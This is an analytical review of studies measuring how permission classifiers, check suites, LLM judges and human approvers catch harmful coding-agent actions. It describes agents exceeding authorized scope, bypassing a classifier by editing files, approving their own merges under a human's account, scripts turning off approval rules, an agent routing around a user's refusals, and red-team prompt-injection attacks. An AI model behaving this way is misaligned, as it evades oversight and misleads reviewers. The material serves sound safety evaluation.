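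Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. They then replaced auto mode's classifier with a gate that runs each command in an isolated container, reports the effects to a language model, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects them. With this gate, 6.9% of the tasks ended in harm. It also blocked fewer harmless versions of the tasks, 2.0% compared with 3.9%. Both gates used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the comparison holds the model constant, but 62.7% isn't the rate for the classifier that Anthropic ships. The new gate works only for effects that stay inside the container, since restoring the earlier state can't recall a message sent over the network.

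When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than work around the block. In most sessions, the stated reason only names the rule that applied, such as "Data Exfiltration". The user can lift many blocks, but has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, for example the branch that a forced update would overwrite. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one more attempt rather than the end of the session.

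### Fifty-two real mistakes

Anthropic's first published figures come from its own employees' use of Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. On 10,000 real tool calls, the false alarm rate was 0.4%. To measure misses, Anthropic used 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. An employee had refused each one, or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode let 17% of them through.

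Nine misses out of 52 would be 17.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%. The interval for the false alarm rate is much narrower, from about 0.3% to 0.5%. The first stage's reported miss rate of 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, so the figures may be averages over repeated runs. Repeated runs would do little to narrow the interval for the miss rate, because they would use the same 52 actions.

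The first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of calls. The second stage cleared about 95% of those false alarms, but it also cleared about 11% of the bad actions the first stage had caught. If one action in 1,000 were bad, only about one alarm in six would be for a bad action, even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's instruction to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the branch's history.

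The 52 actions exclude any that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls used to measure the false alarm rate include file reads and project edits, which skip the classifier and so can't cause false alarms. If they made up half of the calls, the false alarm rate among the calls that the classifier reviewed would be 0.8%.

### Requests that leave the scope open

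*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test of auto mode on requests that don't fully specify what the agent may change. The researchers, from universities in Hong Kong and Zurich, wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each request comes with a list of permitted targets. Other targets closely resemble the permitted ones, such as a colleague's job with the same ticket number.

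The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something outside the list. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, or 81.0%, with a confidence interval from 73.8% to 87.4%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted changes.

The classifier didn't review 36.8% of the 253 changes, because the agent made them by editing a file. When it couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, for example, the agent sometimes edited `jobs.json`, the file that listed the jobs. That file was in the project folder, so the edit went ahead without review. The agent made 51 of the 142 forbidden changes this way. The classifier reviewed the other 91 and let 64 of them (70.3%) through. It also blocked 31.9% of the permitted changes it reviewed.

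The share of unreviewed changes depends on the test's layout. Real job queues are rarely stored as files in the project folder, although settings for servers and data pipelines often are. The labels are also uncertain, because a language model assigned them. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

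*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark on a newer version, Claude Code 2.1.311, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier. The classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%). These counts include only actions that reached the classifier, so the comparable miss rate from April is 70.3%, not 81.0%. Twenty-four actions are too few to establish an improvement. The classifier's verdicts also varied. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions in two later comparisons, it missed 10 in one and 16 in the other.

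In the original runs, the classifier blocked 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that could be chance. It distinguished them poorly mainly because nobody had told it what the user permitted. Yang and colleagues tested three coding products, whose agents proposed 143 forbidden actions in total. For 132 of these, the rule forbidding the action appeared in neither the request nor any tool result. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say to delete only the user's own files.

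The researchers then added a statement of the permitted environment, owner and, in most cases, software component to each request. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarms from 42% to 2%. This is a best case, because the researchers derived the statements from the benchmark's answer key. When they reran the three agents from the start with the fuller requests, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

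The classifier's failures weren't entirely due to missing information. Its instructions are to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's examples of actions that auto mode should block, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. By that standard, the classifier should have blocked many of the forbidden actions in the benchmark, but it would then have blocked many permitted ones too, because the agent had chosen their targets in the same way.

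### Planted commands and paid testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares auto mode with the manual approval it replaces. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also measured whether auto mode would block the same commands.

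| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode caught 937 (89%). A second review by these testers would have added little, because they refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Those six would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have refused about 16.

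Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Habit plausibly explains the decline, since users in ordinary sessions also approve nearly every prompt. But Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. Testers who clicked through quickly would have seen more prompts, so part of the decline could reflect differences between testers.

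The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database was at risk. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the trial provides no evidence about ambiguous requests. Anthropic doesn't report a false alarm rate for the trial, and a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The announcement doesn't list the commands or identify the classifier's version. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about agent security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that 11% of the harmful actions would still have gone through.

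### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session's harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, rates a 7. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

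Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how often the safety system flags sessions in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode ones. Manual approval would then look slightly safer. Anthropic reports neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

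Users also choose their own mode. If they tend to keep manual approval for work on live systems, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if users review every prompt carefully. The study can't give a miss rate because it doesn't count the bad actions that auto mode stopped.

### Deliberate attacks

Two outside groups attacked auto mode in cooperation with Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

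The miss rate on the shared and unseen attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%. The combined set includes the attacks Anthropic had tuned the classifier against, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence of a general improvement. Anthropic doesn't report whether false alarms increased. It also warns that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

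The other group, Trajectory Labs, tested planted instructions in Claude Code 2.1.205 in July 2026, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But even with all permission checks off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or less than one in 720. Auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent, so the result mostly reflects how well the models themselves resist these attacks.

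The 720 attempts also aren't independent, because they repeat the same 72 scenarios. If each scenario is counted once, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would develop new ones against the current models.

To test a gate separately from the agent, *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made the agent propose calls that its task didn't need and recorded the gate's verdicts. In one banking task from AgentDojo, the agent must read a landlord's notice and update the monthly rent payment. Checking the account balance is an unneeded call, and so is redirecting another payment to an attacker. *Ajar* weighted each call by its potential harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible transfer.

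Auto mode, with Sonnet 5 making the decisions, allowed 30% of the unneeded calls by weight. A simple list that permitted each task's required tools with any arguments would have allowed 36%. But auto mode refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of the calls the agent was entitled to make for its tasks, and the task completion rate fell from 92.4% to 89.0%. Some of the unneeded calls are harmless, so the 30% isn't a miss rate for dangerous actions.

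Sharma and colleagues also found that auto mode allowed every call needed for 74 of 581 planted attacks (13%). This is compatible with 0 of 720, because a real attack must first persuade the agent to propose those calls, and they skipped that step. The scenarios also differ. When the researchers put their instructions in the user's message instead of the system prompt, auto mode allowed every call, as expected of a gate that treats the user's messages as authorization.

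Willison had asked for independent confirmation of the result on planted instructions. Willison (2026) and Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, report that in late August an outside security researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of runs.

### How 11%, 17% and 81% can all be right

A miss rate is an average over the bad actions in a sample. If the sample contains several kinds, then

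overall miss rate = sum of (share of each kind × miss rate for that kind)

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of clear violations and 70% of ambiguous ones, and every bad action that bypasses it also counts as a miss. The same classifier could then produce all three results on three different samples.

| Sample | Clear | Ambiguous | Never reviewed | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly planted, obvious dangers | 91% | 9% | 0% | 11% |
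| Mistakes that people noticed | 82% | 18% | 0% | 17% |
| Requests with an open scope | 0% | 64% | 36% | 81% |

The last row's shares come from Ji and colleagues' data, and the 70% is close to the rate they measured. The 5% and the other shares are invented to show that the results are compatible. The real classifier also changed between March and August. The interval around 17% includes 11%, so those two results wouldn't conflict even if the samples had been alike.

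The studies also use different standards for a bad action. In Anthropic's internal test, an action counted as bad if somebody had objected to it. In the benchmark, it counted if it affected a target missing from a list that neither the agent nor the classifier had seen. In the trial, it counted if the danger was clear from the command alone. To predict its own miss rate, a company would need to know how often its developers make requests without specifying their scope, and how many important records the agent can change by editing project files.

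### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic published the August figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The same announcement claimed that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic had a commercial reason to want favorable results, and it chose which comparisons to make. A vendor recorded the testers' answers and outside groups ran the attacks, which makes errors in the individual results less likely. But Anthropic could still choose favorable tests, such as comparing auto mode with testers who approved most of the dangerous commands.

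Anthropic published some unfavorable statements about its own product. It called the 17% miss rate "the honest number" and wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action. It also warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The outside researchers had their own reasons to look for failures, since Ji and colleagues designed their benchmark as a stress test and Wu and colleagues were proposing a competing gate. Their higher failure rates therefore don't show that Anthropic's figures are biased.

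Even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the trial's testers did, they would catch only 54%, compared with auto mode's 89%. The trial therefore supports auto mode over routine clicking when the danger is obvious. None of these studies compared the classifier with people on ambiguous requests, where a user who knows which jobs are her own might do much better than a classifier that doesn't.

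## Records from check suites in production

Several groups have studied auto mode closely, but a company may have a dozen checks around its agent without having measured any of them. Some may never run, and others may never raise an alarm or may raise one almost every time. Experiments rarely reveal these defects, because researchers usually make sure a check works before they test it. A company can find them in the records of its running system by comparing each check's alarms with how the agent's work turned out.

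### Thirteen checks around one agent

In *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, Xu (2026) examined an agent that turns users' written requests into interactive browser programs, called builds. An AI judge scores each build from images and can trigger another attempt. Separate automated checks read the build's source code, or load the build in a browser and try it out. The operators wanted to know which checks were good enough to become hard gates, which block a build when they fire.

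A useful gate has to fire more often on broken builds than on acceptable ones. Xu counted a build as broken if the judge rejected it or a user reported that it didn't work, and as acceptable if it passed the judge, went live and drew no complaint. Xu used a sample of 550 builds to test five checks that load the build, and a sample of 350 to test eight checks that read the source code. The table shows some of the results.

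| Check | Fired on broken builds | Fired on acceptable builds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| script-error | 63 of 235 (26.8%) | 15 of 315 (4.8%) | 22.0 points |
| engine-metadata | 57 of 175 (32.6%) | 28 of 175 (16.0%) | 16.6 points |
| version-pinning | 29 of 175 (16.6%) | 15 of 175 (8.6%) | 8.0 points |
| interaction-smoke | 50 of 235 (21.3%) | 73 of 315 (23.2%) | −1.9 points |
| editable-schema | 174 of 175 (99.4%) | 175 of 175 (100%) | −0.6 points |
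| blank-frame (two versions) | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 | 0 points |

After correcting for the number of checks tested, Xu found that only script-error and engine-metadata separated broken builds from acceptable ones. Version-pinning and one other check gave weaker results that could be due to chance. Without the correction, there would be about a 49% chance that at least one of 13 independent checks looked significant at the usual 5% level, even if all of them were useless.

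The results for the remaining nine checks were indistinguishable from chance. A larger sample would probably not make them useful as gates, because their 95% confidence intervals rule out a difference of more than about six percentage points between the two groups. Three of the nine never fired. Another three fired on at least 96% of builds in both groups. One of these, editable-schema, would have blocked 349 of the 350 builds if used as a hard gate.

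Even script-error would raise more false alarms than correct ones if only 10% of builds were broken. It would correctly flag 2.7% of all builds and wrongly flag 4.3%. A narrower version, which counts only errors the program doesn't handle, flagged 39 broken builds and one acceptable one. If 10% of builds were broken, about 85% of its alarms would be correct, although that estimate is based on a single false alarm.

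Because the labels depend partly on the judge, a good check could look useless. An image may not show that a button does nothing, and a build with that fault counts as acceptable unless a user complains. Xu also assessed each check alone, so the results don't show what each one adds to the others. The results come from convenience samples of one system over a short period.

### Skipped checks recorded as passes

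Four of the five checks that load the build did not run on every build. The testing software skips any build it classifies as unsafe to probe, and the pipeline then records the check as passed. Across four sets of builds, Xu found that the software had skipped 144 of 895 broken builds (16.1%) but only one of 972 acceptable ones (0.1%). Some builds may be in more than one set, but the pattern held in each set, with skip rates for broken builds between 15.6% and 16.6%.

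Let s be the share of broken builds that the software skips, and d the share that a check detects among the broken builds it runs on. A skipped build never raises an alarm, so

share of all broken builds detected = (1 − s) × d

With s = 0.161, a check that detects half of the broken builds it runs on detects 42% of all broken builds. A perfect check, with d = 1, detects 84%, which is the limit for any check in this system that has to probe a live build. Developers can raise that limit only by running the check on more of the broken builds or by no longer counting skips as passes.

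A skip is good evidence that a build is broken. In the 550-build sample, the software skipped 39 broken builds and one acceptable one. The narrower version of script-error has the same counts, which suggests that the software skips builds whose scripts crash, although Xu doesn't make this connection. If so, script-error already flags the builds that the other checks skip, and the 84% would limit each of those checks but not the whole suite.

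Some development platforms count skipped checks as successful by design. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a check that a change must pass counts as successful if its status is "success", "skipped" or "neutral". According to *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, CircleCI, which runs automated tests, had planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes but decided against it so that required checks would have to run.

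*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that passed builds for about two weeks without running all its checks. The gate was not built for agents, but the fault could occur in any suite. On one run, a database was not set up, so neither of the two checks for false alarms ran, and only six of the eight consistency checks did. The gate counted failures only among checks that had produced a result, so where none had, it found no failures and passed the build. This is a case of the vacuous satisfaction described earlier. The only outward sign was that the run finished in 48 seconds, because much of the work was not done.

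The repaired gate compares the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and it failed the next build. Jeon recommends testing any gate with an input on which every check fails to run.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports a similar fault in an agent's harness. A step that checks data types had never run because an earlier step always ended the job first, yet the job still reported success.

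### Checks that run and detect nothing

Two of the three checks that never fired in Xu's sample were meant to detect blank screens, a fault that users report directly. Xu tested one of them on screenshots of 239 builds that people had labelled, 90 of them as blank. It fired on none of the 90, so with 95% confidence it detects at most 3.3% of blank screens. It also raised no false alarms on the other 149 builds, so a developer who measured only false alarms would have found no errors.

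The detector samples points across the screen and fires only if they all have nearly the same colour. Xu tested whether a threshold on the screen's average brightness could identify blank builds. Blank builds are darker on average, but they overlap so much with acceptable builds that the best threshold would catch 84% of blank builds and also flag 66% of acceptable ones. The detector therefore needs to measure something other than average brightness. Xu doesn't report how many people labelled the screenshots or how often they agreed.

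A programming mistake can also disable a check completely. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent whose operators had written 827 checks on its code and settings. For months, 67 of these did nothing. The software that ran the checks looked for each check's code under one field name, but these 67 had it under another, so it ran an empty program, which produced no error and counted as a pass. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking a rule and getting no alarm.

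Wu also reviewed 15 of the system's failures and concluded that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them. This is partly because the sample excluded problems that the checks had caught in time. The checks added after the failures would largely block a repeat in 13 cases.

A check may also report nothing because the agent no longer makes the mistake. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) replayed five past mistakes of coding agents on a newer model, with and without the fix for each. The agent completed four of the tasks, and in three of them the mistake did not occur even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without the check, and in neither of the two completed runs with it. Three runs per condition are too few to justify removing a check, but replaying the original task is an easy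 way to look for obsolete checks.

A guard against dangerous commands in the same project did block 13 of 19 recursive deletions over about three and a half weeks. But it missed a forbidden command that had an extra option in the middle, and it blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command.

### Recording whether a check ran

Xu proposes recording one of three values for each check: it fired, it ran without firing, or it did not run. A record with only "pass" and "fail" merges the last two. "Did not run" differs from a runtime monitor's inconclusive verdict, because a monitor that returns one has run. The three values would have exposed the skipped probes, but not Wu's 67 empty checks, which would have been recorded as running without firing. Finding the empty checks requires deliberately committing a violation that each one should catch.

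The right response to a check that did not run depends on the reason. Jeon's repaired gate fails the build when a check does not run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running the check again, because a fault in the check is no reason to reject the work. A rerun makes sense if a database was temporarily unavailable. In Xu's system, the broken build probably prevented the check from running, so treating the skip as an alarm would make more sense.

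Developers should also record every rerun. If they repeat an unreliable check until it passes, some bad work will get through by luck. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a study of 1,960 Java projects in which about two thirds of the builds that developers reran gave a different result on the same code.

An experiment supports keeping an even more detailed record. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had coding agents write programs that play the video game Seaquest, along with checks meant to reveal failures. One program checked that the number of divers on board rises by one whenever its submarine reaches a diver. The researchers then changed the game so that divers swim away. The submarine never reached a diver again, so the check never gave a verdict, and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

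An alarm for checks that failed unusually often missed 61% of such breakdowns. When it also covered checks that were confirmed unusually often or rarely, it missed 15%, while false alarms rose from 3% to 4%. The researchers had chosen the alarm's settings using the same data. On other programs, it missed 11% to 20% of breakdowns when the same model had written the programs, and 48% when other models had.

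The judge in Xu's system also listed no issue for 32.5% of its rejections across tens of thousands of builds, so a developer investigating one of those rejections would have nothing to start from. These gaps make Xu's labels less reliable, because the judge's rejections helped determine which builds counted as broken.

### A judge whose notes never reached the gate

In Im's experiment, an LLM judge passed most of the failed episodes. A judge can also detect problems that never reach the gate. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) audited the judge and release gate of an agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. They compared the gate's verdicts with a human review of the full conversations.

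In one batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that the review found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it failed none, although the review confirmed 23 defects. The researchers roughly estimate that the gate caught about 18% of recurring problems across all batches. The 95% confidence interval for the two-out-of-nine result alone is 6% to 55%.

The judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 conversations, and all 220 conversations passed the gate. The gate was not connected to the judge's scores or notes, and it could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

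The judge's scoring form also lacked a category for the state of an order, though it had categories for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization. Of 114 notes about order confirmation or the shopping cart, the judge filed 113 under brand voice. In one test, a customer mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should check the cart for dairy before placing the order, but the judge filed this kind of problem under brand voice too.

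The 18% therefore measures the gate as built, not how well the judge would do if its notes counted. Counting them could cause many false alarms. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, whereas two people who read 80 of the test conversations found defects in only 16 between them. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the notes were right. The conversations came from a program that generates test dialogues and emphasizes difficult situations, so the rates could differ with real customers.

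A company that knows its gate's error rates can estimate how many conversations are really bad. If A is the share that the gate flags, d its detection rate and f its false alarm rate, then

share of conversations that are bad = (A − f) / (d − f)

If a gate flags 10% of conversations, detects 20% of the bad ones and never raises a false alarm, then half of all conversations are bad. If the gate flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less, however many conversations are bad. The company then needs people to read some conversations to learn anything about the true rate.

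### Approvals that agents submitted

Approval records can mislead even when the gate enforces its rule correctly. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) analyzes the records of Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Manji is the company's technical lead and directed many of the coding agents in the study. From 3 October 2026, a pull request (a proposed code change) could be merged into the main branch of the company's shared code on GitHub only if it passed tests and an account other than its author's approved it. The company planned to use these approvals as evidence in a security audit.

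All 263 merges up to 16 October, excluding automatic package updates, met the rule. In 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent working through Manji's account, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by Manji. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs of agent work.

Manji made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agents. A person may therefore have reviewed many of the 71 changes, but Manji kept no record of which ones. The other 192 merges each had approval from one of the two software engineers on Manji's team, but that doesn't guarantee that a person read the code. One of the engineers reported that review agents read the changes and draft the reviews, while the engineer checks the findings and makes the decision.

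Because the agents used Manji's account, they could also change the rule. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the requirement ten seconds later. On 1 October, while enforcement was off for urgent security work, a script read a summary status instead of the required test's result and logged four merges as passed. Three had failed the test, and the test had not run on the fourth before it was merged.

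The rule also covered only some branches. On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds. Six of them had changed since an engineer approved them, and their tests didn't start until 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. This broke no rule, and the engineer approved the combined change before it reached the main branch. But the history attributes all seven merges to the technical lead.

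Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from named people, and letting only people change that rule. Separate accounts alone are not enough, because on GitHub an account with permission to open pull requests can also approve those opened by others. The company had not yet tried these measures when the study ended. The case comes from one company with an engineering team of three, including Manji. He chose which incidents to record, but the merge and approval counts come from GitHub's records and saved agent sessions.

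## Surveys and usage data on the people who approve actions

A person who approves an agent's actions is also a check, and can raise false alarms and miss bad actions. They judge only the actions that produce a prompt. Manji's records showed that agents can submit approvals under a person's name. Even when the person approves the action themselves, the record doesn't show what they read.

### Actions that run without a prompt

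In Claude Code's manual mode, users can write standing allow rules, which let matching commands run without an approval prompt. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Some rules are narrow, such as permission to run a code formatter. Others allow every Python command and so permit almost anything. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow every shell command and another 43% for rules like the Python one. It's unclear whether these are shares of all users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of users with rules, in which case about half did.

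A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so users were not asked to approve any actions in them at first. New users approve actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study. Experienced users also interrupt agents more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), although The Decoder describes the increase as small. Some users may therefore be watching the agent instead of approving each step.

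### What developers report about their approvals

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited the developers in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and offered $6 for a valid response.

They received 583 submissions and discarded almost two thirds. They removed 122 for reasons such as missing answers, duplicates and failed attention checks, and another 251 because they took under 13 minutes. Manual review removed seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". All 251 fast responses came from social media and referrals, where they made up two thirds of the submissions that had passed the earlier checks. Some careless or machine-written responses that took longer probably remain,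 but the main results are in the same direction among the 79 Prolific respondents, a group from which the 13-minute minimum removed nobody.

The survey covered seven types of action, such as reading secret files, running destructive commands and changing deployment settings. The table shows how many developers often approve at least one type without close review.

| Group | Often approve at least one type without close review |
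|---|---|
| All respondents | 130 of 203 (64%) |
| Carefully review most or all generated code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Carefully review less of it | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Aware of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Aware of none | 20 of 46 (43%) |

The sample is too small to show whether the gap between 61% and 67% is real or due to chance. Careful code review doesn't guarantee careful approval of actions, but the two may be related. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier action types without close review.

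For any single type of action, the share was lower, from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. If each developer's habits for the seven types were independent, at least 81% would have been lax about at least one type (1 − 0.79⁷). The actual figure was 64%, so the same people tend to be lax about several types. This fits the survey's finding that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied far more between developers than between kinds of work.

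Developers who knew of incidents had about three times the odds of often approving something without close review, and adjusting for how much they used agents barely changed this. Developers who give agents more freedom may come across more problems, and people who tend to agree with survey questions would say yes to both, so the result doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers rely on watching the agent rather than reading prompts, but they couldn't test this.

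The survey can't give a miss rate, because it doesn't show what respondents approved, whether any of it was harmful, or whether a closer look would have revealed the harm. Approving a familiar command quickly can be sensible. The survey also had no question about allow rules, so its results combine answers from some respondents about every command their agent runs with answers from others about only the unusual ones.

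Answers also depend on how the question is worded. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default, yet 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. A third said they had become less careful over time.

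About three quarters of respondents look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Closer scrutiny helps when the danger is visible in the request, which it wasn't in the lamp refund.

After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

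For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about oversight beyond permission prompts. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The developers set limits in advance, agreed on plans with the agent and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched it work. But in the later surveys, 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watch the output and intervene when needed, and 69% of Salerno and colleagues' said they interrupt or redirect agents. The interviewed developers mostly assigned small tasks that finished quickly, which may explain the difference.

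To save time, these developers often checked a substitute for the result. They treated an agreed plan as a description of what the agent had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One took agreement between two agents as a sign that an answer was sound, although the studies of LLM judges showed that models often make the same mistakes. Another had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month before, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". The interviews had few participants, mostly from one company, so they show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

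### Two readings of a 97% approval rate

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the August figure was 97%. Anthropic doesn't describe the sample behind either number, so the increase may not reflect a change in behavior. Users who disliked prompts could have moved to auto mode in the meantime, leaving a different group in manual mode.

Anthropic reads the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many prompts, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate itself can't separate the two explanations. If r is the share of prompts that are for bad actions, m the share of bad actions the user approves, and f the share of acceptable actions the user refuses, then

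approval rate = rm + (1 − r)(1 − f)

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a bad action and the user refuses 3% of the acceptable actions. The approval rate is 96.9% if the user refuses every bad action and 97.0% if the user approves them all.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't approve everything. But a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and a plan gives them more to object to than a single command does. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore reflects both how closely people review and how often they find something they dislike.

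People can also look carefully and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code. They tested the code and looked at its output, but none of them ran the check that could have revealed a hidden fault. Permission prompts often make problems harder to spot. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

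Better data could separate these explanations:

- Experts could label a random sample of approved actions, with access to the project and the user's request. If almost none were harmful, the high approval rate would be no cause for concern.
- Researchers could repeat Anthropic's trial of planted commands with developers working on their own projects, which would measure misses directly.
- Logs could show whether users take longer over a risky deletion than over a routine test run. If they don't, they are probably not reading.
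- An experiment could show the same request with and without its effects. If people catch more bad actions when they see the effects, missing information was part of the problem.

To measure fatigue, researchers would also have to vary at random how many prompts come before the dangerous one.

### Fewer and larger decisions

One way to reduce approval prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, and automatically approve actions inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts save people effort, but the figure doesn't show that they judge the remaining ones any better.

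Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this by having 113 people with no professional software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when prompted | All overreaching actions blocked |
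|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model for some, the person for the rest | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

With the model's help, seven of every ten prompts were for overreaching actions, compared with seven of 18 without it. People still didn't refuse a larger share of the overreaching actions. The study took about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue to develop, so it can't show how people respond after hundreds of prompts.

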